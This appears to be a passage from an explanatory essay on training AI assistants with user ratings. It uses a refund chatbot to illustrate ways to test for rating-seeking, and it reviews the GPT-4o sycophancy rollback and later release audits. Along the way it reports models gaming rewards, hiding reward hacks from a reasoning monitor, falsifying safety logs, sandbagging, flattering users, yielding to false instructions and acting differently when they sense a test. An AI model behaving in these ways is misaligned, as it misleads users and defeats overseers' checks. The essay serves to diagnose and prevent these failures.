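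That figure includes only what models write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Even so, if an ordinary shop chatbot asks for a thumbs-up, I think the request is more likely a habit reinforced by ratings than part of a plan to obtain reward.

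### Testing the refund assistant

The possible explanations lead to different predictions, which the shop can check.

| Why the assistant asks | Which customers it asks most | What it does with the answer | If it learns that ratings don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase copied from text | All alike | Nothing in particular | Keeps asking |
| Question needed for the task | Those with an unclear or unsolved problem | Changes its next step | Keeps asking |
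| Rule for gathering data | Those the rule selects | Stores it for training | Keeps asking until the shop changes the rule |
| Habit selected by ratings | Those likely to rate it well | Little | Keeps asking |
| Pursuit of ratings | Those likely to rate it well | Little, or uses it to win a better rating | Stops |

To test whether the assistant's requests for feedback depend on the rating it expects, the shop takes a set of old refund chats, cuts each one off before the assistant's last reply, and has two versions of the assistant finish it: the current one and the one from before any training on ratings. Suppose the older version asks for feedback in 12% of chats with an approved claim and 10% of chats with a correct refusal, while the current version asks in 30% and 4%. Both versions completed the same chats, so training must have caused the change, which was to ask more often when a high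 rating is likely and less often when it isn't. If the task required the question, the assistant would ask more often after refusals, since those customers may still need something. The test can't show whether the assistant is pursuing ratings or has only learned a habit, because both would produce the same numbers.

To test whether the assistant uses the customer's answer, the shop replays one chat with different answers. The assistant has told a customer that the deadline for returning a phone has passed, and asks, "Did that help?" In one replay the customer says, "No, I meant the charger, which came last week." A useful assistant would then look up the charger. If it instead wishes the customer a lovely day, as it does after a yes, it is not using the answer.

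In another copy, the customer replies, "No, I'm really disappointed." The claim hasn't changed, so the assistant should stand by its refusal, perhaps while offering a repair. If it hints that the shop might make an exception, it is using the answer to improve its rating. The shop therefore has to check how the answer changes the assistant's behavior, as well as whether it does.

**Does the request persist when ratings don't count?** An easy test is to add a line to the assistant's instructions saying that the shop will delete all ratings from this chat and use them for nothing. The line has to rule out every use, because otherwise a model that wanted to be deployed would still have a reason to ask. If the assistant keeps asking, the natural explanation is habit. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because an assistant that wanted to benefit from the ratings would stop, but so would a considerate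 one that didn't want to ask customers for ratings nobody will read.

The assistant might also recognise the instruction as a test. Højmark and colleagues report that one model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Another, GPT-5.5, treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote the code users preferred. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs through training rather than through the prompt.

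The shop could borrow their design if it can train its own copies of the model. It would train copy A on documents describing a grader that rewards requests for ratings and customers who dislike them. Copy B's documents would describe a grader that penalises such requests and customers who like them. The documents should describe only these preferences and never show an assistant acting on them, or the copies might imitate that assistant. The shop would then subtract how often B asks for ratings from how often A does.

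If A asks in 40% of chats and B in 10%, the assistant follows the grader over its customers, and the reverse result means it follows the customers. With 300 chats for each copy, the margin of error on either 30-point gap is about 6.5 points. If both ask in about 25%, the request looks like a habit, provided the copies have absorbed the documents. The shop should check that they have before running the test, because Højmark and colleagues found that in some settings their models seldom recalled what they had learned.

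The request affects the customer the same way whether it comes from a habit or a goal, but knowing which helps the shop predict how the assistant will behave when circumstances change. A habit will probably continue after the shop stops collecting ratings, whereas an assistant that pursues ratings will adapt to whatever it infers the shop now measures.

### Penalising the request

The shop might prefer to skip the diagnosis and penalise the assistant whenever it asks for a rating. This would probably stop the requests, but it could leave their cause in place.

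*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that shows the danger. A penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the use of words related to hacking fell by 61% over a small training run, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

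If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google did not use the run for any production model, and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

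A customer can see a request for a rating, unlike a model's private reasoning, but the same thing can happen if ratings remain the reward. In the earlier example, asking a happy customer for a rating raised the expected reward by 0.12. Suppose the parting line "It made my day to help you!" raises the chance that the same customer leaves a rating from 5% to 12%. This adds $0.07 \times 0.8 = 0.056$ to the expected reward, so without a penalty the assistant does better by asking outright. If the shop subtracts 0.2 for each explicit request, asking lowers the expected reward by 0.08, and the parting line becomes the better choice. The shop then counts no explicit requests, but its ratings still come disproportionately from happy customers.

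When a model writes less about graders in its reasoning, the drop is hard to interpret even if its behaviour also improves. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late o3 checkpoint with the released model in a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs. Reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, both rates rose.

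It would be safer for the shop to stop rewarding requests than to punish them. The app could invite a random sample of customers to rate their chats, and the shop could train only on those ratings. The assistant could then no longer bring in extra happy raters by asking, although it could still try to influence the ratings of invited customers. If the shop retrained the original model on these ratings and the new version rarely asked for ratings, the old way of collecting them probably produced the habit. This comparison is only meaningful if the shop tracks the number of requests without including it in the reward.

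## Deciding whether a model trained on ratings should be released

Whatever the shop does about its ratings, it has to decide whether to release each new version to customers. In April 2025, OpenAI wrongly released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it later published an account of how its review had failed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

To build a ChatGPT update, OpenAI's researchers test many small changes separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and then evaluate that model for release. The changes in this update were meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. For the feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

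The combined model looked good in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model at length before a release. In this case they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite this vague unease because its numbers were good.

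OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

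### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI's account of its own decisions is reliable, because the company knows what it tested and why it went ahead. Its explanation of the model's behaviour is more tentative, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". It writes that each of the changes may have played a part. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

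Changes that look harmless one at a time could easily make a model more flattering when combined. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point below a plain one on the primary reward. The thumbs reward gives flattery an extra 0.6 points, memory adds 0.3 by making the compliments more personal, and the remaining changes add 0.2. The plain reply still scores higher with any one of these, but all three together put flattery 0.1 points ahead, and training starts to make it more common.

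OpenAI could test the explanation by training the same update without the thumbs reward and checking whether the flattery disappears. Neither of its two statements reports such an experiment, gives the weight of the thumbs reward, or describes the primary reward. The first statement, from a few days earlier, presents thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, so this update may not have been the first to train on them in some form. The episode is good evidence of how a review can fail, but weaker evidence of how much flattery a thumbs reward causes by itself.

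### Why the A/B test looked good

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so it can establish that the new version caused a change in ratings. Whether the change was an improvement is a separate matter. Write $\Delta h$ for the part of the change that comes from helpfulness and $\Delta b$ for the part that comes from everything else, such as flattery. The test measures

$$\Delta h + \Delta b + \text{noise},$$

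and adding users reduces only the noise. Suppose a new version loses 2 points of approval because it helps less and gains 5 because it flatters more. The test will show a gain of about 3 points. If approval is around 80%, the margin of error is 3.5 points with 1,000 users per version and 0.35 points with 100,000. The bigger test makes the developer more confident in the worse model.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators". If a developer both trains and tests a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same quirks affect both, so the test rewards sycophancy instead of detecting it. OpenAI's A/B tests also use side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but people may well prefer a model that flatters them and return to it.

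One likely reason the public objected within days is that people were reading each other's conversations, and flattery is easier to recognise when a stranger receives it. Another likely reason is that people tire of compliments. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and a short test would miss such a change.

### What OpenAI changed

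After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

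The company did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful. In its first statement, it proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. Later that year, the chief executive pushed to make better use of user feedback, which shows that the commercial motive remained.

### What laboratories now measure

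System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give some idea of how the reviews have changed. OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the advances of GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that led to 65% to 80% fewer replies falling short of the company's standards for mental health conversations. OpenAI then added two topics to its standard pre-release review: signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

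OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of these topics in long simulated conversations. A simulated user tries to draw out bad replies and responds to what the model writes, and the score counts every reply. Counting every reply matters for sycophancy, because a model can go along with a user for nine turns and correct itself in the tenth. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Separate tests for users under 18 also cover emotional reliance, with a stricter standard than for adults.

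These tests use deliberately hard cases, so their failure rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported measurements from live traffic alongside them, which show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour has shifted. For GPT-5.5, it also estimated the rate of disallowed content on a sample that resembles real traffic. A developer needs both kinds of figure because rare failures can be severe and mild ones can affect millions of people.

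Anthropic measures sycophancy more directly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model sets up a scenario and plays the user, and a judge model scores the result on several dozen qualities. These include sycophancy (unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition), encouragement of delusions, and whether the model's actions were good for the user. The judge also scores whether the model was a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

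This last score matters because a developer can lower sycophancy by making a model contradict people more, whether or not they are wrong. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models, but it was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a wet blanket. In June, Anthropic had reported a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic but gave wet-blanket replies slightly more often. Two models can't establish that reducing sycophancy causes more wet-blanket replies, but anyone who measured only sycophancy would have missed the increase.

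The audit has weaknesses, several of which Anthropic lists. The scenarios are simulated, most are in English, and few of the conversations are very long. The judge also scores nearly every session on every quality, even when the topic makes a fault unlikely. If only 5% of sessions are likely to elicit flattery, a 4-point rise in their flattery scores on a 10-point scale raises the overall average by just 0.2.

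The model may also notice that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a check of Mythos 5.2's internal workings found signs of awareness that seemed to affect its behavior in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for the older Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, which readers would need to adjust the scores.

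### A release check for the shop

The shop needs a much smaller review, and it can start with the parts that involve no customers.

The shop first checks task outcomes. It has the new version answer 400 old refund questions, half asked too late for a refund and half in time, and compares the answers with the delivery dates. The test includes claims made in time because an assistant that refused everyone would get every late claim right. If the new version wrongly approves none of the 200 late claims, its true error rate on late claims is probably below 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that zero failures in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$.

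The next test is whether the model stays honest when the truth is unwelcome. The shop repeats the late questions with some pressure added and counts how often the answer changes. The customer has been loyal for years, was told yes by someone on the phone, or threatens a bad rating. A public test called MASK similarly establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt told the model to assert something false, such as that the moon landing was faked, it more often went along if it judged the claim to cause little harm. The shop should therefore test with the system prompt it actually uses, especially if that prompt tells the assistant to keep customers happy. It should also include customers who are right to push back.

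A version that passes can go to a small random group of customers, while the rest keep the old one. The shop asks a sample from each group for a rating when the chat ends and another sample two weeks later. If the new version leads by 3 points at first and trails by 4 points later, the later result deserves more weight. About 770 late ratings per version would reduce the margin of error to 4 points. A developer who releases a new version every few hours would have to skip this step or slow down.

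The shop then breaks the results down by use and by group. Suppose 2% of customers mention money trouble, and harm means talking a customer out of a refund the shop owes them.

| Customers | Share of all customers | Harm with the old version | Harm with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention money trouble | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 1.8% |

The new version's average rate of harmful chats is $0.02 \times 40\% + 0.98 \times 1\% = 1.78\%$. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random chats from each version would expect to find about 10 harmful ones from the old version and 18 from the new, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reviewer would need about 3,500 chats per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. In the affected group alone, 20 chats per version would usually be enough, since about 8 of the new version's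 would be harmful and probably none of the old version's.

The calculation is easy once the shop knows which group to check. It can choose obvious groups in advance, such as customers who mention debt, illness or bereavement, and write test conversations for groups too small to sample. But a model can target people by a cue as arbitrary as red objects, so the shop should also sort chats by topic and look for topics where ratings rose sharply. Testing 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level will produce about one false alarm, so the shop should read the chats in any group that is flagged.

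People who know the subject should do that reading. The refund chats need someone who understands consumer law, and the chats with customers short of money perhaps need a debt adviser. These readers shouldn't know which version wrote which chat. Besides a random selection, they should get the chats where the new version's predicted rating rose most, because those are likely to show whatever it has learned about pleasing people. An expert may feel that something is wrong without being able to name it, as some of OpenAI's testers did. The shop should treat that as a reason to wait until somebody has found the cause.

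These tests are of little use if the shop decides what counts as failure after it has seen a 3-point gain in approval. Before the first test, it should write down what will stop the release. This might be a single wrong yes among the 200 late claims, a rise in harm in any group that the expert readers confirm, or an objection from two of five readers that nobody can explain. The shop should also write down what would make it withdraw the version after release, and keep the old version ready to restore.

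A fixed rule can still be a bad one, as Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates suggests. The shop can revise its rule between releases, but not during one. The rule also has to cover repairs. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that changes to the system prompt on its own chat site largely fixed the problem. Such a repair works only where the prompt applies. If the shop fixes a fault by changing its prompt, it should rerun the tests with the new prompt and check everywhere else it uses the model.

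### Four uses of ratings

A review catches faults that training has already produced. The number of faults depends partly on how the developer uses ratings, and developers disagree about how to use them.

Cursor's engineers argue most boldly for using feedback as a reward, claiming that real users will expose a model that cheats. Han and colleagues at Meta used heart reactions directly as a reward. OpenAI did the same with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The case for using feedback as a reward is strongest where users can check the result themselves and other rewards cover what they can't check. Its weakness is that a model is under the most pressure to game feedback when that feedback is its reward.

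Using ratings to filter training replies puts less optimization pressure on the model than using them as a reward in reinforcement learning. The ratings help choose which existing replies the model will imitate, and people can read the selection before training starts. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* used predicted thumbs-up to help rank replies but did not use them in reinforcement learning. Repeated filtering weakens this protection. If 4% of candidate replies flatter the user and each round of filtering doubles that share, it reaches 64% after four rounds.

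Ratings can also show people which conversations to read. If refund chats get many thumbs-down, someone can read them to find out whether the assistant was wrong or the customers were merely disappointed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* comes close to this position. In a related use of complaints, OpenAI collects conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors, then counts how often the new model makes any error in them and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. However, such a collection contains only errors that users noticed and minded. A shop that relied on complaints would hear little from customers who were wrongly told yes, so it should also look into sudden rises in approval.

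Emmett Shear, who led OpenAI for a few days in 2023, argued after the GPT-4o update that the training signal should not come from users. A model that games a mathematics test produces some bad mathematics, but in Shear's view one that games user metrics will manipulate users. If developers follow his advice, they don't have to foresee every way a model might please users, because training no longer rewards any of them. But they lose information that users have and annotators can only guess. Training can also still reward the approval of other people. Anthropic, for example, pays workers to choose between replies, and a model can charm them too, though less easily than someone with a stake in the answer. And a developer who trains ten versions without user ratings, then releases the one that users like best, is still selecting for approval.
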